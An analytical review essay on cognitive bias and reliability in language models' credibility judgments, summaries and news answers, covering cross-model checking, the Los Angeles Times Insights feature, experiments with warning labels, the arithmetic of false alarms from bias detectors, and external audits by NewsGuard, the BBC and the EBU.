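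A different model can still be a useful checker. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models that accepted or rejected one another's solutions. Checking worked better when the two models came from different families, and checkers accepted more wrong answers when the solutions resembled their own. Checking helped most in math and logic and less on questions that depend on factual knowledge. It may therefore help less with credibility judgments, which often depend on knowing the facts.

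Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second reviewer helps find 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The scoring program may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because many of Claude's reviews were in English and the answer key was in Korean.

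### Questions without a cue and the cost of a second call

Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate the model is after an audit on questions without a cue. Their proposed system skips the audit for these questions, but this avoids harm only if the detector recognizes that there is no cue. No cue in their test pointed to the right answer, as in the authority test by Yin and colleagues, so the results can't show whether the audit overcorrects.

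In Zhang and Shrestha's experiments on ordinary questions, accuracy fell significantly in 22 of 48 combinations when the weaker model of a pair reviewed the stronger one. In one, Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on programming tasks by 12.0 points. Using a weaker model as the auditor to save money could therefore do more harm than good.

A second call roughly doubles the response time on audited questions. Wang and colleagues found that their system cost 1.8 times as much as a single call on average, but most of their questions contained cues. If only one question in ten triggered an audit and both calls cost the same, the average would be 1.1 times the cost of a single call. Zhang and Shrestha found that reviewing every answer cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as using the stronger model alone. Having both models answer independently and choosing between their answers was cheaper than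 review and 2.7 to 4.2 points more accurate on average.

An audit makes the most sense when a developer can't replace the first model, perhaps because the company has trained it for a special task. Wang and colleagues also mention rules about where data may be stored as a reason to keep a particular judge. But the auditor receives the full question and the first model's reasoning, so a hospital that can't send patient records to another company's model can't use that model as an auditor either.

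## Correcting slanted summaries and warning readers as they read

Most of the methods so far correct a verdict, such as a choice between two answers. A slanted summary is harder to correct because a text has many acceptable summaries, and a misleading one may contain no false sentences. If a model summarizes a film review and leaves out the critic's main complaint, readers get a better impression of the film than the critic had. Developers can try to make the model write more faithful summaries, or they can leave the summary unchanged and show readers a warning, which is the third remedy Liu and He propose.

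### How often summaries change a text's tone

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from CNN and NPR. GPT-4o-mini labeled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases. The researchers also measured how similar each summary's text was to the beginning, middle and end of the original. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. They count this as primacy bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what comes first.

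The preprint, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), has lower averages, 21.86% for changed sentiment and 5.94% for primacy bias. The averages rose because Alessa and colleagues later added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, at a peer reviewer's request. These two changed the sentiment in 35.5% of their summaries and showed primacy bias in 18.5%. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

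Most of the changes were mild. The four original models often turned a positive review or a negative interview into a neutral summary, but none swapped positive and negative in more than 4% of cases.

Some of the changes may be labeling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review were independent of its errors on the summary, the two labels would differ for about 15% of faithful summaries (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). That is about the same as the 14.5% to 16.0% of Amazon reviews whose sentiment GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models changed. But the errors are probably not independent, since an ambiguous review tends to have an ambiguous summary, so labeling errors likely affect fewer than 15% of faithful summaries.

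One example in the preprint shows how hard the labeling is. In a review, a customer likes a tablet's apps and speed but complains about its storage and battery and is returning it. The summary mentions the apps, the complaints and the return. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative, although many readers would see little difference between them.

The primacy measure has a similar problem, because the beginning of a text may deserve more attention. Alessa and colleagues argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The academic who oversaw the peer review replied that if this were true, there would be no point in summarizing.

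The paper also reports that models "hallucinate" on 60.33% of questions about news from after their training data ends (57.33% in the preprint). Hallucination usually means inventing facts, but the models in this test only had to judge whether a news item was true or false. The 60.33% equals the average rate at which three models in the preprint called true items false. One of them, Phi-3-mini, called 91% of the true items and 98% of the falsified ones false. A model with no information about an event can only guess. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes the 60% as errors about product reviews, but the figure comes only from the news test.

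### What the 18 fixes did

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 fixes on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini. Eight changed the prompt, two summarized the text in pieces and combined the results, two changed the order of the text, and six changed how the model picks each word. The table covers four of the fixes and gives the percentage of summaries whose sentiment differed from the original. These figures come from the preprint.

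| Fix | Llama-3-8B, reviews | Interviews | Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | Interviews | Phi-3-mini, reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 21.9% | 14.9% | 22.1% | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Warning to preserve the sentiment | 15.2% | 21.0% | 24.0% | 20.9% | 25.5% | 24.9% |
| Equal space for beginning, middle and end | 15.1% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 29.4% | 22.6% | 27.8% |
| Making negative words less likely | 13.6% | 24.9% | 18.9% | 29.6% | 25.0% | 28.9% |
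| Keeping the wording about equally predictable throughout | 13.8% | 31.3% | 20.0% | 31.2% | 33.2% | 34.3% |

The only large improvements were on Phi-3-mini's review summaries, which were the worst to begin with. On interviews, the warning was the only fix that helped all three models, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 1,000 interviews, differences that small could be due to chance. The warning also raised Llama-3.2-3B's rate on reviews by 9.1 points.

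Alessa and colleagues call making negative words less likely the most effective fix for sentiment because it gave Llama-3-8B its lowest rate of sentiment changes on reviews, an improvement of nine reviews in 1,000. On interviews, the fix made all three models worse, probably because their most common change was already from negative to neutral. Suppressing negative words can only make summaries less negative, so it suits only models that are too harsh.

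The fixes seemed to make primacy bias worse, but this result is doubtful. Llama-3-8B's rate on reviews was 7.0% without a fix and between 21.8% and 22.9% with each of five very different prompts. Prompts that different are unlikely to all have the same effect, so the increase probably came from something the five runs shared, such as longer summaries. Even giving each third of the review equal space raised the rate to 15.1%. However, this fix brought Llama's summaries closer to all three parts of the review than any other fix did, so it may still be useful when a summary must cover a whole document.

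For the news questions, Alessa and colleagues gave each model a true item and a falsified version of it, then counted how often the model got both right. Random guessing would score 25%. The best fix was asking the model to mark each answer as high or low confidence. This raised Phi-3-mini's score from 8% to 29% and Llama-3.2-3B's from 15% to 23%, but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 21% to 19%. Telling the models when their training data ended lowered all three scores.

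The confidence marks would have been a poor way to warn readers about wrong answers. Llama-3-8B marked 99.9% of its answers about falsified recent news as high confidence, although only 37% of them were correct.

### Whether a slanted summary changes a decision

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change in tone affects what people buy. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or model summaries and said whether they would buy the product. Those who read the summaries said yes in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

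According to the published abstract, people were "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is about 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 60%. This increase also applies only to cases the researchers deliberately chose, in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. In the preprint, such changes occurred in only about 4% of each model's review summaries, and the most common change was from positive to neutral.

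The experiment is therefore good evidence that a badly slanted summary can change a decision, at least a hypothetical one about buying headphones or a radio. It doesn't show that ordinary model summaries increase sales, because the summaries weren't a random sample. A peer reviewer also objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that it can't show whether models summarize better or worse than people.

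### Scientific summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) did compare models with human writers in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific papers, testing the newest model in March 2025. They looked for conclusions that were broader than the original because the summary applied a result to a whole category instead of the people studied, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

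One paper found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses and the 26-week period and added a safety claim that was not in the paper's conclusion.

Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts on the same 100 medical abstracts. One asked for a summary, another told the model to work step by step, and the third told it to avoid inaccuracies. The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one broad conclusion. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves had one.

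| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made matters worse for five of the six models. Across all the abstracts, it multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). This is not the same as making a broad conclusion about twice as likely, as Peters and Chin-Yee describe it, because odds are not probabilities. An odds ratio of 1.90 would raise a probability of 50%, for example, to 66%. The effect varied greatly between models. DeepSeek's rate rose by 41 percentage points, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose by six, an increase that could be chance with 100 abstracts.

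It is unclear why the prompt backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. The request for accuracy may also have produced longer summaries, which would have had more chances to include a broad conclusion. One such conclusion was enough for a summary to count as broad, and the analysis did not adjust for length. The study tested only one wording of the request, and another might work better.

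To compare the models with people, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 full medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. This is a demanding comparison, because specialists writing for other doctors probably exaggerate less than a university press office would.

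Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, worked better than asking for accuracy. Reducing it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. People who use a chatbot's website usually can't change this setting. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers automatically add an instruction to report results in the past tense, but a summary written that way could still leave out the doses.

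Some broad conclusions are justified. If coffee did not increase a certain kind of extra heartbeat in a trial, "coffee does not increase" it may be a fair summary, but the scoring counts the change of tense whether or not the evidence supports it. Even a summary that keeps the authors' wording can mislead. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that members of the public interpret general statements about research differently from scientists, and that models may infer more from them than the authors intended.

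### The Los Angeles Times "Insights" feature

If a text can't be made neutral, readers could get a label and another point of view beside it. The *Los Angeles Times* introduced such a feature, Insights, on March 3, 2025. Insights labels the political viewpoint of articles written by people. It doesn't flag cognitive bias in a model, but it shows what can happen when AI comments on a text as people read it.

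The Los Angeles Times developed Insights with two technology companies, Particle and Perplexity AI (Deseret News, 2025). A reader who clicks a button beside an opinion piece sees it labeled Left, Center Left, Center, Center Right or Right (TheWrap, *LA Times Embraces AI to Give 'Political Rating' Bias Meter*). Below the label are a summary of the piece and some opposing views. For example, Insights labeled a column criticizing the Trump administration for removing LGBTQ+ symbols from government bodies as center-left, and included the view that policies promoting LGBTQ+ visibility conflict with traditional family values, which it attributed to conservative advocates (Euronews, 2025). The newspaper tells readers that its editorial staff does not create this material.

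Within a day, Insights caused trouble on a column by Gustavo Arellano about the Ku Klux Klan's history in a California city. Under the heading "Different Views on the Topic", it displayed a statement that local histories occasionally describe the Klan of the 1920s as a product of white Protestant culture responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". A *New York Times* reporter noticed the passage, and the newspaper removed Insights from the column a few hours later, according to The Decoder. The newspaper kept the feature on other opinion pieces.

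Many people took the passage as a defense of the Klan, and TheWrap ran the headline *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*. But the passage's last four words criticize the histories it describes, and Arellano pointed out that news reports had left those words out. Managing editor Hector Becerra told a staff meeting in April that the passage did not defend the Klan but was so awkwardly written that people misread it, TheWrap reported in *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*.

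The heading probably made the misreading worse, because readers expected the text below it to argue against the column. A tool that adds opposing views to every opinion piece has to find them even when the piece is mostly about well-established history. Adding viewpoints to training data carries a similar risk.

The "bias meter" that the newspaper abandoned is separate from Insights. The owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, had wanted a meter like those on some media-rating websites, but the newspaper never launched it. In April 2025 the newspaper was still using Insights on opinion pieces, though not on news articles. Its page describing Insights was still online in July 2026, but that doesn't show whether new columns have the feature.

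There is little evidence of how Insights affected readers. Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025) reported that the newspaper's management had not answered questions about how readers were responding, so it is unclear whether the labels helped people judge an argument or just encouraged them to dismiss columns from the other side.

### Experiments on warnings and uncertainty marks

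Controlled experiments have tested related warnings on AI answers. A useful warning makes people rely less on wrong answers without making them rely much less on right ones. A warning that lowers trust in both equally only makes people use the system less.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of discouraging people from trusting a model too much. The first was a disclaimer that the model has limitations. The second used color to highlight words where the model's uncertainty was high. In the third, the model's advice implied an answer but left people to work it out, for example by omitting the last step of a calculation. The experiment randomly assigned 400 people to one of these versions or to ordinary advice. They answered logic questions from a law school admission test and made estimates from images.

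*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes from this experiment that warnings change people's awareness more easily than their behavior. Making people do more of the work can change how much they rely on the model overall, but it may not help them tell good advice from bad. This is discouraging for the use of flags, because a reader may notice and understand a flag and still accept the biased answer.

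Earlier experiments with other AI systems also give little reason to expect much from a confidence score. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes one in which people relied on the system about equally whether it displayed confidence below 30% or above 70%. Results were mixed across several such experiments.

Uncertain wording can also confuse readers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that some people changed their beliefs in the opposite direction from the answer they had read, and linked this to uncertain wording and to misunderstanding which side the answer supported. A warning that an answer may be biased, with no further explanation, could cause the same confusion.

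Giving readers something they can check may work better than a general warning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used a large experiment to test how explanations, sources and inconsistencies affect people's reliance on answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer, which is authority bias in the reader rather than the model.

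None of these experiments tested a flag for cognitive bias in a model's credibility judgments, and no published trial appears to have done so. A good trial would show people verdicts that a cue had changed and verdicts that it had not, with and without flags, and measure how often they accepted each kind. It would also need large groups, such as the 814 people who saw plain AI answers and the 817 who saw color-coded uncertainty in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). With groups of that size, the 95% margin of error for a difference in a yes-or-no outcome is at most about five percentage points, compared with about 14 for groups of 100.

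That experiment also compared highlighting both certain and uncertain statements with highlighting only uncertain ones. A trial of bias flags should include a similar comparison, because readers may assume that unflagged text has passed a check.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even if readers respond sensibly to flags, many flags may be false alarms. Trained bias detectors and activation monitors have the same problem. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are biased, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are biased, and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound outputs, so 95 of its 140 flags, or about two in three, are wrong.

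In general, if *b* is the share of outputs that are biased, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of sound outputs that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

The table uses the same detector and changes only how common the bias is. The last row uses the rate at which summaries changed a text's sentiment in Alessa and colleagues' study.

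| Outputs that are biased | Right flags per 1,000 outputs | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 26.42% | 238 | 74 | 24% |

The same detector could therefore be useful for changes in tone and almost useless for a rare bias.

Reducing false alarms improves the reliability of a detector's flags much more than catching the last few biased outputs does. Suppose 5% of outputs are biased and the detector flags 10% of the sound ones. If it catches 90% of the biased outputs, 68% of its flags are wrong, and catching all of them only lowers that to 66%. With the catch rate still at 90%, cutting the false-alarm rate to 4.7% would make half of the flags right, and cutting it to about 0.5% would make nine in ten right.

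A flag is informative even if most flags are wrong. In the 5% example, a flagged output has a 32% chance of being biased, compared with 0.6% for an unflagged one. A flagged output is therefore worth checking again, but rejecting every flagged output would discard 95 sound ones to avoid 45 biased ones.

For this reason, it may be better to send flagged outputs to a second check before showing readers anything. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, it would confirm about 40 of the 45 correct flags and only about 10 of the 95 false ones, so about four in five of the remaining flags would be correct. The second check would run on only the 14% of outputs that the first had flagged. However, about 10 of the 50 biased outputs would reach readers without a flag, instead of five. False alarms would also fall less if the two checks made similar mistakes,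 as models from different companies often do.

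## External audits of chatbots' source ratings and news answers

Liu and He propose regular external audits as the last of their four remedies. Academics, broadcasters and companies that rate news sites have audited chatbots since at least 2023. Most of these audits count wrong answers, but a wrong answer isn't necessarily evidence of cognitive bias. A cue may have misled the model, or the model may have read an outdated web page.

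### Model ratings of 2,286 news outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, tested how language models judge the credibility of real news outlets. They downloaded the homepages of websites already rated by NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites. They removed the code and menus and gave the remaining text to six models: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The models labeled each outlet reliable or unreliable, placed it on a political scale from left to right, and listed keywords that explained the verdict. The prompt didn't define "reliable". Each model saw one outlet at a time, so other pages couldn't influence its verdict the way the decoys did in Liu and He's experiment.

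All six models gave usable answers for 2,286 outlets, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of the reliable outlets (about 380), and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35% (about 416). As with bias flags, a larger share of the rejections would be mistakes if unreliable sources were rarer than in this sample. If one source in ten were unreliable, about three-quarters of the sources that GPT-4o mini rejected would be reliable.

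Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that also rates news outlets, had scored 916 of the same outlets. The models often agreed with more than 90% of its ratings of high or low credibility. GPT-4o mini rated 75% of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini's ratings were more evenly split. The models could choose only reliable or unreliable, and neither label is correct for a medium-credibility outlet, so these differences may mean only that some models have a stricter threshold.

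Loru and colleagues also checked whether the errors depended on an outlet's politics. They repeatedly drew 40 outlets from each combination of political leaning and reliability, so that each group counted equally. Among the outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models misclassified right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often appear together in training text, so a model may mistake ordinary conservative outlets for conspiracy sites that use some of the same words. They don't think the errors show a partisan preference.

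That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. NewsGuard's "reliable" category covers scores from 60 to 100. If the right-leaning outlets in the sample tended to score closer to 60, a strict model would reject more of them even if it ignored politics. A paired test could distinguish between the two explanations, for example by giving a model the same homepage twice with only the politicians' names and parties swapped.

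In another experiment, Loru and colleagues gave the models only an outlet's web address. They scored the verdicts using F1, which is 1 when a classifier finds every case it should and raises no false alarms. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 with the homepage text to 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models therefore seem to have based much of their verdict on what they had learned about the outlet in training. If so, a model might keep rating a respected local newspaper as reliable after a new owner had filled it with fabricated stories.

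### How models and people reached their verdicts

To compare the models with people, Loru and colleagues recruited 50 participants in Rome and built a system of agents that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both the participants and the agents chose five of six criteria and ranked them, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and then called the outlet reliable or unreliable. The participants rated 37 Italian outlets, but some websites blocked the agents, which left 27 for the comparison.

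Participants and agents both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents consistently put transparency about ownership in their top three, whereas participants rarely chose it and often ranked it last. Participants gave more weight to professional writing and to whether the language seemed manipulative. The agents rejected every outlet NewsGuard rated unreliable and many it rated reliable. They also rejected 77% of the outlets participants trusted. The participants' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's.

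Loru and colleagues conclude that people judge an outlet by reasoning about its content, while models approximate a judgment from word associations. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when a plausible verdict replaces checking. The models' keywords for unreliable outlets repeatedly included "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state", and those for reliable outlets repeatedly included "local news". This evidence is only suggestive, because the keywords a model gives to explain a verdict may not reflect how it reached that verdict. Schuster and colleagues found that models' stated preferences among invented sources often contradicted their choices.

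The evidence about people is even weaker, because nobody observed how the participants reasoned, and their verdicts matched the professional ratings only about as well as chance. On ownership, the agents' criteria were closer than the participants' to those of the professionals, because NewsGuard scores outlets partly on whether they disclose their owners.

### Whether professional ratings can serve as the standard

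An audit of source ratings needs a benchmark, such as NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard's journalists score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors, separates news from opinion and reveals its ownership. NewsGuard counts sites that score 60 or more as reliable. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* compared NewsGuard's ratings with two earlier lists. NewsGuard rated 88% of the sites on a list of fake-news publishers as unreliable and 99% of the sites on a list of mainstream outlets as reliable. This suggests that its ratings agree well with other people's judgment in clear cases.

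Conservative critics in the United States accuse NewsGuard of marking down right-leaning outlets. The company calls its criteria "apolitical and transparent" (NewsGuard, 2025). Loru and colleagues' political finding would hold even if the critics were right, because the right-leaning outlets that still passed must then be unusually sound, and the models had even less reason to reject them. The finding could be an artifact of NewsGuard's ratings only if they were too lenient toward right-leaning outlets.

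A more serious objection is that a rating describes an outlet's usual practices, not the truth of a particular story. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a claim spread that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Flight records showed no such landing, and the airline denied it. But Talbot and Olson (2025) report in *AI False Claims Monitor* that the claim had appeared in the British newspaper *The Telegraph*, which NewsGuard scored at 75 out of 100, and on the Australian site News.com.au, which scored 100. Six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact. A model that trusted outlets exactly as NewsGuard does would probably have made the same mistake.

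People also disagree about who should set the standard. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider comes close to exercising editorial control when it decides which sources are trustworthy. A partisan website can be a legitimate part of public debate and still be a poor source for a factual claim. As a lighter alternative, they mention letting users choose which websites a chatbot may draw on.

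The result of an audit also depends on how the auditor asks. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 against Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of outlets' factual reporting as low, mixed or high. When they gave the model an outlet's name and asked for the rating, it was right 51.0% of the time, while always answering "high" would have scored 57.1%. They then asked it 18 narrower questions about each outlet, such as the outlet's stance on a public figure, and trained a simple classifier on the answers, which raised accuracy to 80.6%. The model evidently had useful information that the direct question did not bring out. It also did better on popular and American outlets, so an audit limited to famous American newspapers would overestimate its knowledge.

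### Which sources the newer chatbots cite

Nobody appears to have repeated Loru and colleagues' comparison on models released in 2026. More recent audits examine the sources chatbots cite when they search the web, which is closer to how people use them.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from 28 online communities to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They scored each citation mainly on whether that type of source suited the subject and whether the cited page supported the sentence that cited it. To judge whether a source type suited the subject, they used a grid that specialists had checked. A personal blog, for instance, may be good enough for a cooking question but not for a medical one.

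Of about 761,000 citations, 27.1% came from unsuitable sources and 30.6% misrepresented the page they cited. Models that did well on one score often did badly on the other. Of GPT-5's citations, 8.0% came from unsuitable sources and 42.3% misrepresented the page, compared with 30.1% and 12.3% for Claude Haiku. An auditor who checked only one score would therefore have recommended GPT-5 for its choice of sources or Claude Haiku for its accuracy.

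Most of the variation in citation quality was between companies, not between models from the same company. Seo and colleagues think this suggests that the search system behind a chatbot matters more than the model. If so, debiasing the model would do little to improve the quality of the sources it cites.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the scores, although its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on samples of 200. Seo and colleagues could also download only 58.3% of the cited pages. Forums blocked downloads most often, so the researchers consider their failure rates to be minimums.

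Einarsson and colleagues had human experts judge the sources that Google's Gemini used to answer questions. They were testing their university's public information service about the European Union before its relaunch for Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. Gemini answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that the service had already vetted and once by searching the web. The experts objected to at least one source in 35% of the web-search answers they reviewed (65 of 187), usually because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to the vetted articles much less often, and only because the articles, which dated from 2011 to 2013, were out of date. Those articles also left many questions unanswered.

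They then ran the web search with and without a list of trusted websites in the prompt. The list raised the share of citations to those websites only from 12% to 21%, which suggests that asking a model to prefer good sources is a weak remedy on the open web. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon instead reranked the search results before the model saw the pages.

### Two rounds of tests by public broadcasters

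Measuring whether chatbots are improving takes more than one audit. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, describes two rounds of tests on questions about the news. The BBC ran the first in December 2024 and joined the EBU for a larger one in May and June 2025.

In the second round, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting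 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

Gemini accounts for much of the total. It had a significant problem, mostly with sourcing, in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. All four had accuracy problems at similar rates, in 18% to 22% of answers.

Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so only its results can be compared over time. It graded 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The margins in the table are calculated from those counts, assuming the answers are independent.

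| Significant problem | First round | Second round | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% | −14 points | ±8 |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | −6 points | ±7 |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% | −9 points | ±6 |
| Opinion not separated from fact | 12% | 3% | −9 points | ±4 |

The overall improvement is too large to be due to chance, but the improvement in accuracy could be. The two rounds also differed in ways unrelated to the models' quality. The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. If the free versions were weaker, the real improvement was larger than the table shows.

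The choice of questions also has a large effect. In the larger study, journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Adding a few more easy questions could lower the overall rate by several points without any change in the assistants.

The graders were well qualified but had a stake in the results. They worked for the news organizations whose reporting the assistants had used, and the EBU is asking the technology companies behind those assistants to give publishers more control over their content. Most of the examples in the EBU's report are easy to check, however. In one, an assistant named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

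### NewsGuard's recurring tests of false claims

NewsGuard runs the longest series of these audits, the *AI False Claims Monitor*. Each round uses ten false claims that are currently spreading online. Analysts ask every chatbot about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. This gives 30 answers per chatbot. The analysts classify each answer as a refutation, a failure to answer, or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it includes a warning to be cautious.

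NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The table lists both figures alongside those from other rounds. Its last column excludes cases where a chatbot did not answer.

| Round | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Refuted the claim | False share of the answers given |
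|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The doubling depends on the starting point. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* reports that in the first round the chatbots repeated the false claim in 90 of 300 answers, or 30%, so the rise from then to August 2025 is only five percentage points. Over the same period, the share of correct refutations rose from 41% to 65%. Both shares rose because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer, so a company could truthfully report that its industry had become much better at refuting false claims even as it spread more of them.

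NewsGuard's explanation is that chatbots gained live web search, so they no longer say that an event is too recent for them, but now draw on a web that propagandists have filled with false stories. This would fit the timing. An auditor could test the explanation by asking the same chatbot the same questions with web search on and off.

The rate also varies too much from month to month to reveal a trend over one year. It was 20% in July 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and 35% a month later. Some chatbots changed in that time, but much of the difference probably comes from the new set of claims, because some claims are far more convincing than others. If the share of chatbots that repeat a claim varies between claims with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average for ten claims has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, and the difference between two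 rounds has a margin of about 22 points. A rise from 18% to 35% would be within that second margin. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, close to the rate at the start of the series, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

Scores for single chatbots are even less certain. Euronews reported that rates of false answers in August 2025 ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 17% and ChatGPT at 40%. Each chatbot was scored on 30 answers, so Claude gave three false answers and Gemini gave five. That difference is too small to take seriously, though the gap between Claude and Pi is large enough.

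NewsGuard warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that anyone who repeats a test weeks later will probably get different answers. By then, chatbots can find articles that refute the claim, and the companies may have updated their models. The answer can also depend on the user's location, subscription and earlier conversations. These are fair reasons not to dismiss a single round's results when a later test differs, but they also make it harder to tell whether a better score reflects a better chatbot.

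Critics have objected that the leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke false answers. NewsGuard calls this "a feature, not a bug", because some people come to a chatbot with assumptions or an agenda. The tests resemble some real uses, but the 35% is not the rate a person asking neutral questions would encounter.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells its data to AI developers and cites the 35% figure to promote its own answer service. It does give researchers prompts on request so that they can check the findings.

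### Comparing chatbots with ordinary search

In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, asking one neutral and one leading question about each. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time.

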